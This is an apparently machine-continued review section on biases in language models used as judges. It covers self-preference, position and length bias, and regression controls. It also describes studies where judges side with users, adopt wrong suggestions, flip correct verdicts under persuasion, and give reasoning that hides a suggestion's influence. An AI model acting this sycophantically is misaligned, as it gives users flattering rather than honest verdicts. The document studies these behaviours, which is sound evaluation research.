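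This evidence is limited because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge that scored highest for self-preference. The six models they could analyse were small models from 2023, and three scored below zero. The researchers later found the same preference for low-perplexity text in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but the data had no human votes on those models' own answers.

Self-preference might come from self-recognition instead of familiarity. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models to change how well they could identify their own text, and found that self-preference rose in line with this ability. A judge should also favour equally predictable text that it didn't write if familiarity is the cause, but not if recognition is. The two causes may overlap, though, since a model could recognise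 its own text partly because it is predictable.

### Holding quality fixed

Later studies have tried to control for the quality of the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that some apparent self-preference arose because the judge's own answer was better. When answers can't be checked, researchers often use human votes or other models' scores instead. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Comparing judges with people should control for most of the differences in quality that people notice, but not for the effects of familiarity, length and formatting if these influence the judge more than they influence people.

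Raters also use scales differently, which complicates comparing a judge's scores with those of other raters. *Play Favorites* criticises earlier studies for assuming that model and human scores have the same distribution. If a judge scores every answer generously, the gap between its scores for its own answers and the human scores will look like self-preference.

Some confounds remain even when an answer can be checked. A judge that answered a question wrongly may find it hard to assess answers to that question, and pick a wrong one for that reason. Roytburg and colleagues allow for this by using another model's inferior answer as a comparison. They applied this method to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets.

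On a reading comprehension dataset, Qwen-2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 30.0%. Its probability of voting for other models' wrong answers was 6.5 points higher, so the 30.0% is not evidence of self-preference. Llama-4-Scout did favor its own wrong answers, voting for them with a probability of 35.3%, 6.5 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance in this comparison, so much of the apparent self-preference came from judges' errors on hard questions.

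Some self-preference remained in this comparison. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Gemma-2-9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points more than other models' inferior answers. The comparison controls for whether an answer is inferior, but not for its length, formatting or familiarity, so the remaining preference could have several causes.

Chae and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion about self-preference using the sets of story constraints from their label experiment. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections above other models' by the widest margin, but nearly every judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad, the researchers found no sign of self-preference. They also found no significant self-preference when they analysed all ten judges and allowed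 the effect to vary between them. The same ten judges had given higher scores to items labelled as their own, so for this task, being told that they had made a selection influenced them more than actually having made it. But the selections contained no prose, so the judges had little chance to recognise their own style.

### Comparing judges instead of answers

Another way to hold quality fixed is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, because its family's answers came from a different model.

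The support a judge gives a family is the average share of comparisons it awards that family, with half a point for a tie or a verdict that changes with the order. The obvious measure of bias is the support a judge gives its own family minus the average support it gives the other three. The researchers instead compared the support a family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges. The two measures give very different results:

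| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Own judge minus other judges (points) | Own family minus other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

On the obvious measure, in the last column, Qwen looks very biased and Yi looks unbiased. But Qwen gave the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and across the four families this measure has a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. To see why, write the support that judge j gives family c as

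P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc.

b_c is how well the family does with all the judges, and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from this one. The four values of b add up to zero, and so do the γ terms for any one judge or any one family. If a judge's own family has strength b_f, the other three have an average strength of −b_f/3. Comparing its own family with the others therefore gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which mixes strength with bias. Comparing judges on the same family gives (4/3)γ_ff, because b_f is the same for every judge and cancels out.

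On this measure, all four families got significantly more support from their own judges, by an average of 6.7 points. This result is relative, so it can't show whether a Yi judge overrates Yi's answers or the other judges underrate them. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts. On 248 pairs where two people had agreed on a verdict without knowing which models wrote the answers, the own-family effect was 0.370 in log-odds before the control and 0.382 after it. This check is useful but noisy, since the two people agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they labelled.

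The researchers also controlled for length and for a general measure of style similarity, but that measure does not capture individual habits such as markdown, lists or hedging. If judges from the Gemma family prefer how Gemma models format their answers, the study would count this as family preference. *Beyond the Surface* also identifies writing style as an influence on self-preference, so this possibility deserves a separate test.

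The study also provides newer evidence on familiarity. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their regression, the own-family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds.

This supports familiarity as an explanation but doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Both models in a family might have learned to write clearly, which would make their text better and also more predictable to each other. A direct test would change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same, which the researchers recommend but did not do. And if family preference works through familiarity, controlling for familiarity removes part of the effect being measured. Someone who wants to know how much a Qwen judge helps Qwen on a leaderboard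 needs the 0.299 figure, whatever its cause.

### Distinguishing position bias from noise

Judging every pair in both orders shows how often a judge changes its answer, but some of those changes could be random. Awuni and colleagues give a simple way to tell random changes from those caused by position. Suppose a judge ignores position and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently. It will pick different answers in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, again independently, will pick different answers with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%.

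Across the panel, the verdict reversed in 55.4% of pairs. Gemma reversed its verdict in 78.8%. Random inconsistency alone can't explain that rate, but it fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time, whatever the content. Llama and Qwen reversed theirs in 47.3% and 42.1%, which could be due to noise, position bias or both. Repeating identical prompts, as Shi and colleagues did with GPT-4, would help separate noise from position bias. These judges are older open-weight models, so their rates are weak evidence about newer ones, but the test applies to any judge.

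Strong position bias can also mask family preference. Every reversed pair counts as half a point for each side, so a Gemma judge's preference for Gemma's answers could affect the result in only about a fifth of its pairs. When the researchers kept only the pairs with the same winner in both orders, the average family effect rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. They don't treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because the selection also changes which judges and kinds of pair are in the sample.

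### Controlling for length and style by regression

When researchers can't vary each feature themselves, they can collect many verdicts and use regression to estimate the features' effects together. For example, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate in 2024 for AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each system's answers with a baseline's. They fitted a model of the verdicts that included the difference in length between the two answers, then used it to predict the win rate if both had been equally long.

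*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) describes style control, a similar method that LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, published for its leaderboard. The leaderboard uses human votes, but the statistics would be the same for an LLM judge. Style control uses a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms, like that of Xu and colleagues, but gives each model a single strength for all its answers. In the first version, the extra terms covered length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The length term uses (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), where L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

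After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Of the style features, length had the largest effect, and markdown had much less. In Soumik's tests, by contrast, four of the five judges had a larger bias towards markdown than towards length. The two results are compatible, because one comes from people voting on ordinary answers and the other from models judging edited ones. But the difference is a reason not to apply a correction based on human votes to an LLM judge.

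In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured longer responses, but the fourth, Skywork, did not. Applying the same length correction to all four would therefore have introduced a bias into Skywork's results.

If a feature influences the verdict but is missing from the regression, the estimated effects of the other features can wrongly include its effect. This is called omitted-variable bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time, since users may prefer a faster answer regardless of its content.

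For example, suppose a judge's score for an answer is

score = 0.4 × length + 1.0 × style + other influences,

where style measures the amount of formatting. Suppose also that longer answers tend to have more formatting, so that style rises by 0.5 for each unit of length. If a researcher includes only length in the regression, an answer that is one unit longer will score 0.4 more because of its length and another 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 because of the formatting that usually comes with it. The apparent length effect is therefore 0.9, more than twice the true effect.

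If the researcher then subtracts 0.9 for each unit of length, a long answer in plain prose loses 0.5 too much per unit. The error can also go the other way. If style fell by 0.4 for each unit of length, the apparent length effect would be 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the judge would seem to have no length bias at all. (In a logistic regression, like the one for Chatbot Arena, this arithmetic is only approximate, because adding any variable that predicts the verdict also changes the scale of the other coefficients.)

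Adding style to the regression recovers the true length effect of 0.4, provided the other influences are not related to length or style. But the data must include enough answers that are long and plain, or short and heavily formatted. If the correlation between length and style is 0.9, the standard error of the length effect is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. A larger sample reduces this error, but it can't separate the two effects if long answers always come with bullet points.

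Quality is the hardest variable to include, and it often rises with length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Suppose only quality affects a judge's verdicts, with a coefficient of 1.0, and quality rises by 0.3 for each unit of length. A regression that omits quality would estimate a length bias of 0.3 for a judge that has none, and correcting for it would penalise thorough answers.

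Soumik tested the same five judges on both padding and useful content. For useful content, the tests used 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other had been cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges correctly preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of cases, including Claude and GPT-4o, which showed no preference for padding. In ordinary data, some extra length is padding and some is useful content, so a length coefficient averages the two effects and will change with the mix of answers.

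Comparing different models makes this worse, because a regression's terms for model strength capture only average quality. Even if the regression accounts for one model being generally better and wordier than another, that model's answers may still be longest where they contain the most useful content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis is observational and propose randomised trials of length and markdown. Such a trial could measure the effect of padding accurately, but a length-controlled win rate would still be hard to interpret because it is a prediction for answers of equal length. A model that had to write shorter answers might have left out either padding or useful content.

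## Agreement with the user and the order of the answers

A user's opinion is easier to vary than length or authorship, because it can be attached to either answer without changing the answers. Researchers can therefore cross sycophancy with position bias by testing every combination of which answer the user supports and which comes last. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*.

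### A bet with a friend

The study sampled 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Humans have 24 ribs, for example, but 12 sounds plausible because ribs come in 12 pairs. Each question became a bet, and a model had to name the winner in one or two words.

In the first version, two of the user's friends had made the bet, and the prompts gave their claims in both orders. In the second, the bet was between the user and a friend ("I said that... while my friend said that..."), and the model answered "You" or "Friend". The second version needed four prompts per question, because the user could be right or wrong and could speak first or last. Ben Natan and Tsur ran every prompt 50 times, which gave 10,000 verdicts per model for the first version and 20,000 for the second.

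The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5. (The paper's abstract names Gemini 2.5 Pro and its methods section names Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are different models, so it is unclear which one the Gemini results describe.)

With two friends there is nobody to flatter, so any lean towards one slot is position bias. Gemini and Mistral favoured the friend who came last, by 6.95% and 3.11%. Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant lean. When the user was one of the bettors, the models sided with the user this often:

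| The user is... | The user speaks... | Claude | Mistral | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | First | 81.64% | 80.12% | 84.42% | 89.0% |
| Right | Last | 83.92% | 89.04% | 85.22% | 99.0% |
| Wrong | First | 2.00% | 4.90% | 17.88% | 12.5% |
| Wrong | Last | 4.78% | 7.04% | 24.52% | 23.9% |

A perfect judge would score 100% in the first two rows and 0% in the last two. Every model sided with the user more often when the user spoke last, whether the user was right or wrong.

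### Adding up the two biases

The user is right in half of the bets, so an unbiased judge should side with the user 50% of the time in each order. After averaging over right and wrong claims, we can separate the two biases as we did for length and position. The lean towards the user is the average rate at which the judge sides with the user across both orders, minus 50%. The recency effect is half the difference between the rates in the two orders.

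These figures are simple arithmetic on the table above, and Ben Natan and Tsur do not report them:

| Model | User wins, speaking first | User wins, speaking last | Lean towards the user (points) | Recency effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50.8% | 61.5% | +6.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 54.9% | +3.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral | 42.5% | 48.0% | −4.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude | 41.8% | 44.4% | −6.9 | 1.3 |

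Gemini's bias toward the user and its bias toward whoever speaks last are about the same size. When the user speaks last, the two add up and the user wins 61.5% of the bets. When the user speaks first, they nearly cancel and the user wins 50.8%. Somebody who tested Gemini only with the user's claim first would conclude that it was not sycophantic.

Gemini's accuracy barely changed with the order, so it would not have revealed the problem either. Gemini named the correct winner in 88.3% of bets when the user spoke first and 87.6% when the user spoke last. But the order changed whom the mistakes hurt. With the user first, Gemini wrongly ruled against the user in 11% of the bets the user should have won and for the user in 12.5% of the bets the user should have lost. With the user last, those figures were 1% and 23.9%.

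Mistral tends to side against the user, but recency bias partly offsets this when the user speaks last, bringing the user's share back up to 48.0%. This also makes Mistral more accurate, at 91.0% compared with 87.6% when the user speaks first.

The lean against the user in Mistral and Claude is surprising, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the bet. In two further experiments, each prompt contained a single claim and the user asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?". All four models leaned towards the user, although for one the difference was within the margin of error. (The text puts Claude in both groups.) Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that some models overcompensate when siding with the user would harm somebody else, perhaps because human raters rewarded fairness during training.

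They did not test that explanation, and the order of the answers could also explain the result. The bet templates list the permitted answers as "You" and then "Friend". If that order never changed, a preference for the last-named option would look like a lean against the user. The questions about a single claim took "Yes" or "No", so this preference would not have affected them.

### Is it constructive interference?

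Ben Natan and Tsur conclude that sycophancy and recency are not independent but amplify each other, an effect they call "constructive interference". The term comes from physics, where two waves in step combine into a larger one whose height is the sum of theirs. For the two biases to interact, their effects would have to do more than add. For example, the recency effect could be larger when one of the speakers is the user.

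The bets between the user and a friend can't show on their own whether the two biases interact. Averaged over right and wrong claims, they give only two numbers for each model, which are how often it sides with the user when the user speaks first and how often it does when the user speaks last. Any two such numbers split exactly into a lean toward the user and a recency effect, so nothing is left to estimate an interaction from. A model with both biases will side with the user more often when the user speaks last, even if the biases are independent.

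In bets between two friends, Gemini's recency effect was 6.95 points, compared with about 5.4 when the user was involved. Mistral's was 3.11 points, compared with 2.8. If the user's involvement amplified recency, the effect should have been larger with the user, but it was smaller for both models. On the probability scale, then, agreement with the user and recency appear to simply add together.

However, this comparison depends on what the percentages mean. Ben Natan and Tsur describe them as deviations from the expected 5,000 wins, but it is not clear whether 6.95% is a share of all 10,000 verdicts or of those 5,000. If the percentages are shares of the 5,000, the recency effects without the user shrink to about 3.5 and 1.6 points, and both models show more recency when the user is involved.

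The effective sample is also smaller than the number of calls. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so 50 repeats of a prompt provide little more information than one. Gemini's rise from 89% to 99% amounts to about ten questions. A rough calculation that counts questions instead of calls gives a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between Gemini's two recency effects, which is as large as the difference itself on either reading.

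The two versions also use different answer words. Between two friends, the model had to choose the "first" or "second" friend, so a bias toward the word "second" would count as recency. Claude-v1's bias toward the name "Assistant A" caused the same problem in the 2023 tests. "You" and "Friend" are not tied to a position, so the recency effects in the second version are less likely to reflect a preference for a word.

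GPT-4o is the best candidate for a real interaction. Its recency effect was not significant between two friends but was significant when the user was a party, and then only when the user was wrong. In those cases, speaking last raised the user's share from 17.9% to 24.5%. With 10,000 verdicts, a lean of about 1.3 points would have been significant, so GPT-4o's recency effect between two friends must have been smaller than that, compared with 1.9 points when the user was involved. This difference only hints at an interaction, because it rests on few questions. Claude's recency effect also became significant when the user was involved, but it was only 1.3 points, and that version had twice as many verdicts to detect it.

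Whether two effects interact can depend on the scale. For Gemini, moving the user's answer from first to last raises the rate of siding with the user by nearly equal amounts, 11.4 percentage points when the user is wrong and 10.0 when the user is right. In log-odds, the increases are 0.8 when the user is wrong and 2.5 when the user is right.

The large gap in log-odds is an interaction between order and correctness, so it doesn't show whether the recency effect would occur without the user. It is also sensitive to single answers. A score of 99% means one wrong answer in a hundred, and with two wrong answers the 2.5 would have been 1.8. The other models are also inconsistent. Recency was stronger for Mistral when the user was right (0.7 against 0.4), but stronger for Claude and GPT-4o when the user was wrong (0.9 against 0.2, and 0.4 against 0.1).

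### When the user's side outweighs everything else

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, crossed the same two influences on questions with no answer key. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their" side. Switching the labels and the order gave four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts.

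They measured the log-odds of the answer "You" against "Them" instead of counting verdicts. Relabelling a position as the user's raised the log-odds in its favour by an average of 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Half of that difference is the average bias towards the user in a single prompt. For GPT-4.1 this is about 4.7, enough to give the user a 99% chance of winning an evenly balanced dispute.

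An influence that strong would hide most position biases in the verdicts, but not in the log-odds. Because the experiment crossed the two influences, it could have shown whether order matters more or less when the user takes a side. But Christian and Mazor averaged the two orders before their analysis and left primacy bias to future work.

The bias varied a good deal around these averages. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. The researchers point out that this does not make up for the disputes where it favoured the user. Instructions did not reliably remove the bias either. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed its bias, from 9.3 towards the user to 5.9 against, and Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under every instruction.

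Showing the model the verdict of a blinded copy of itself worked better, reducing sycophancy without eliminating it. The copy read the same dispute in a fresh conversation, with the parties renamed, for example as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 79% of the time, and more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%).

This kind of blinding hides who the user is, but the copy still reads one account first. Any position bias therefore remains, and sycophancy no longer reinforces or counteracts it.

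### Who holds the opinion, and whether the judge reasons first

A prompt can also report the opinion of somebody other than the user. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, added a wrong suggestion to questions and attributed it either to the user ("I think the answer might be...") or to a Stanford professor. They crossed this with whether the model had to reason step by step or answer at once. The table shows how often four of their six models adopted the suggestion on questions they had answered correctly without it:

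| Model | User, no reasoning | User, reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning usually helped, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic. The professor was usually more persuasive than the user, but the two influenced Llama equally without reasoning, and the user influenced it more with reasoning.

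The crossed design can show whether reasoning changes the professor's advantage over the user. In log-odds calculated from the published rates, that advantage fell from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen when the model reasoned, but rose from 1.6 to 2.3 for o3-mini. The two influences seem to interact, in different directions for different models. All of these models are old now, and the direction may well differ again for newer ones.

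The user and the professor never appeared in the same prompt, so it is unknown whether their influence adds up when they agree or cancels when they disagree. Feng and colleagues also did not study the order of the options.

They also report that reasoning can "mask" sycophancy, meaning that it hides the influence from a reader, not that another bias hides it. When a model's reasoning ended in the suggested answer on a question with a known solution, the most common pattern was for the working to support a different answer, or none, and for the conclusion to switch to the suggestion. On questions of opinion, the models tended to list only the advantages of the suggested side.

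The written reasoning was little more informative when it helped a model resist a suggestion that it would have followed without reasoning. In most of these cases, the text did not mention the suggestion. If a judge's explanation does not mention the user's view, a reader cannot infer that the view had no effect.

### Pressure after the verdict

So far, the user has given an opinion before the judge's verdict. A user can also object afterwards, and a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders of the answers may still change it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured stability under reordering and under objection on the same items. It covered nine fairly recent judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 14 tasks, such as rating the safety of a response or deciding whether a person had written a text.

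The consistency tests repeated the prompt, added a random string to it, or presented two opposing arguments in both orders. On average across these tests, the judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts. The pressure tests followed a verdict with anything from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the harshest test, another language model argued against the verdict for ten turns, adapting its arguments as it went, and changed 62–91% of verdicts, depending on the task.

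Consistency poorly predicted behaviour under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge in the first set of tests, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. For individual items, the correlation between stability under a change of order and stability under pressure averaged only 0.37. Disagreement among the nine judges before the pressure began predicted the changes better, with an average correlation of 0.59. This fits the earlier finding that judges are most easily swayed when the contest is close.

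The researchers tested order and pressure separately, not in combination. A correlation of 0.37 suggests that the same items tend to be vulnerable to both, but a combined test would apply the same pressure in both orders and check whether a judge changes its answer more easily when the objection supports the argument it read last.

In 13 of the 14 tasks, rotating through four tactics over ten turns changed fewer verdicts than repeating the most effective one, the claim about the three reviewers. Rotation reduced the effect by replacing most of the strong messages with weaker ones, so this result doesn't show whether the effects of two tactics would add up if both were used in one message.

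Under scripted pressure, 56–63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the correct answer, and against the adaptive persuader 70% did. Some of this is expected, because a judge that is right on 60% of the items and changes verdicts at random would make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The study also selected difficult items, which raises the rate of changed verdicts. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the rate under the scripted tactics was 5–13 percentage points lower.

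### Earlier scores and earlier verdicts

An earlier judgement in the prompt can act like a stated opinion, even when no one in the conversation made it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models acting as judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The prompt contained either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and a previous score. The previous scores were random numbers below 4, so they carried no information about the text.

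Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full history than with none. Scores fell by an average of 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full history. Varying the previous score between 1.0 and 3.9 made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's rating probabilities.

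Each of these conditions adds something to the one before. No prompt gave a previous score without calling the text a revision, so the experiment can't show whether the two cues strengthen each other. The last step also added the attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect of that step to the score.

They did test two instructions both with and without the history, although only for GPT-4.1 and, on the numerical scale, only for one summary. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised the score without history from 4.25 to 4.46 but left the score with history at about 3.8, so the fall grew from 0.43 to 0.63. Telling the judge to disregard the history raised both scores by similar amounts and left a fall of 0.46.

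The same warning worked much better on a different task, labeling 219 marketing messages for compliance with a company's rules. A wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there.

When a judge assesses many items in one conversation, its own earlier verdicts can build up in the same way and affect later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes", mostly "no" or balanced answers. The majority verdict over ten runs changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the majority can also change from one set of runs to another when a model is undecided. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points on the items where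 a model was most uncertain to begin with, compared with 4.1 points on those where it had always given the same answer.

The direction of the shift is harder to establish. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", with models conforming to their earlier answers. But by the paper's own definition of its bias score, a history of mostly "no" answers lowered the share of "no" verdicts by 11 points, and a history of mostly "yes" answers raised the share of "yes" verdicts by 5. Both shifts are towards "yes", and so are those in the appendix examples and the token probabilities. Although the study is good evidence that history changes verdicts, it is poor evidence that judges copy their earlier ones.

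Temkit also tested whether the position of the earlier answers matters. In 50-turn conversations about code, 45 turns were balanced and five had mostly "no" answers. Those five had the same effect whether they were at the start, at the end or spread throughout. Temkit ran this test on only two small models, but the result suggests that the preference in the bets for whatever came last may not extend to a judge's own history. None of the prompts contained a user's opinion. Temkit thinks sycophancy and accumulated history may compound in practice, but testing that would require an experiment that varies both.

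## What correcting one bias does to the others

People who use a commercial model as a judge usually can't retrain it, so the most common corrections involve changing the prompt, or asking more than once and choosing how to combine the replies. Each correction targets one or two known problems, but a new prompt can also change how the judge weighs everything else.

### Four corrections and their targets

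A position swap targets position bias. A program sends the judge the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins, and if its picks differ, the program records a tie.

A scoring rubric is meant to keep length and polish from influencing a verdict through the judge's loose overall impression. In the version Soumik tested in *Judging the Judges*, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and the answer with the higher total wins. Length can still affect the scores, because a padded answer may look more complete.

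Chain-of-thought prompting is meant to reduce quick reactions to surface features such as formatting. It asks the judge to analyse both answers step by step before naming a winner. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, because a model generates text in order.

The combined method puts the rubric and the step-by-step analysis into one prompt, runs it on each pair in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. This takes two judge calls per pair, the same as the plain swap, while the rubric or the reasoning prompt alone takes one.

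### What a position swap lets through

The additive model shows how a wrong verdict can survive a swap. Suppose answer A is longer than answer B but slightly worse, with a quality difference of −0.5. The judge's length bias adds 1.0 in A's favour, and its position bias adds 0.4 for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds that it prefers A are

A first: −0.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.9

A second: −0.5 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.1

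These correspond to probabilities of 71% and 52% for choosing A. A judge that always returns its more probable verdict will choose A both times, so the result looks robust even though A is the worse answer.

The swap stopped position from deciding the verdict, as intended. A judge of this kind gives the same verdict in both orders whenever the rest of the sum (here 0.5) is larger than the position effect. The matching verdicts don't show whether the rest came from quality or from length.

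A stronger position bias would have prevented this mistake. If the position effect were 0.8, the log-odds would be 1.3 with A first and −0.3 with A second, so the verdicts would differ and the program would record a tie. A new prompt that halved the position bias would turn that tie into a win for the worse answer. The length bias would be unchanged, but the position bias would no longer be strong enough to reverse the verdict when the answers are swapped.

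The result is similar for a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run. If the two verdicts are independent, A wins both with a probability of 37%, B wins both with a probability of 14%, and the other 49% of cases are ties. A therefore wins 73% of the verdicts that survive the swap, compared with 62% of single verdicts in a random order. The odds of two independent verdicts multiply, so their log-odds add up:

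(q + b_len + b_pos) + (q + b_len − b_pos) = 2(q + b_len)

Swapping the order of the answers cancels the position bias but counts every other influence twice. This helps when quality is the largest remaining influence. In this example the length bias is larger, so the swap makes the wrong answer more likely to win among the verdicts it keeps. The same doubling may partly explain why the family effect in the study by Awuni and colleagues grew when they kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts.

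### Agreement with people

Soumik compared the four corrections with a plain prompt on 400 MT-Bench pairs that people had already labelled A, B or tie. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label.

| Judge, on MT-Bench | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
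| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined method gave the two largest gains, 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only these gains stayed significant in both of the paper's statistical tests after a correction for 20 comparisons. No method made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

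The second benchmark was LLMBar, a collection of deliberately tricky pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial attractions. Soumik used about 200 of them:

| Judge, on LLMBar | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
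| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Here the swap lowered every judge's score, by between 1.5 and 11.1 points. (The paper's text puts the falls at 4–13 points, which doesn't match its table.)

Much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from ties. The human labels on MT-Bench include 97 ties, while four of the judges each called only 12 to 17 with the plain prompt. The swap turned some of their verdicts into ties, which had a fair chance of matching the human label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the swap corrected 31 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong.

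Judging each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts differ, can't raise the score on LLMBar except through random variation between runs, because a tie is always wrong there. The tie replaces either a correct verdict, which lowers the score, or a wrong one, which leaves it unchanged. GPT-4o's fall of 11.1 points therefore means that it was right in the original order but not in both on about one pair in nine.

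That is useful to know about GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the swap made any bias worse. If a tie earned half a mark and the judge always named a winner, its score with the swap would be the average of its accuracy in the two orders. Whether the swap is worth using depends on what happens to the ties. They identify doubtful pairs, which may help someone who can send those pairs to a human reader, but someone who needs a winner every time loses correct verdicts.

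Ties also help explain Claude's large gain on MT-Bench. With the plain prompt, Claude called 98 ties, one more than the human labels contain, but often on the wrong pairs. Reasoning cut the number to 14 and raised agreement by 7 points. The combined method produced 50 ties, compared with 131 for the plain swap, and Soumik attributes the difference to more consistent verdicts across the two orders.

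The counts suggest a different explanation. The swap added 33 ties to Claude's plain verdicts, and the combined method produced 36 more ties than reasoning alone, so Claude seems to have been about as sensitive to order as before, but much less inclined to call a tie in the first place. This comparison is rough because the combined prompt also contains the rubric. None of the other four judges had fewer ties with the combined method than with the swap.

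The swap can't explain all of Llama's results on LLMBar, because the rubric alone lowered its score by 8 points. Llama may have given both answers the same total more often, since its ties on MT-Bench rose from 14 to 30 with the rubric. The criteria may also have led it to score superficially thorough answers higher.

### Side effects on style and length

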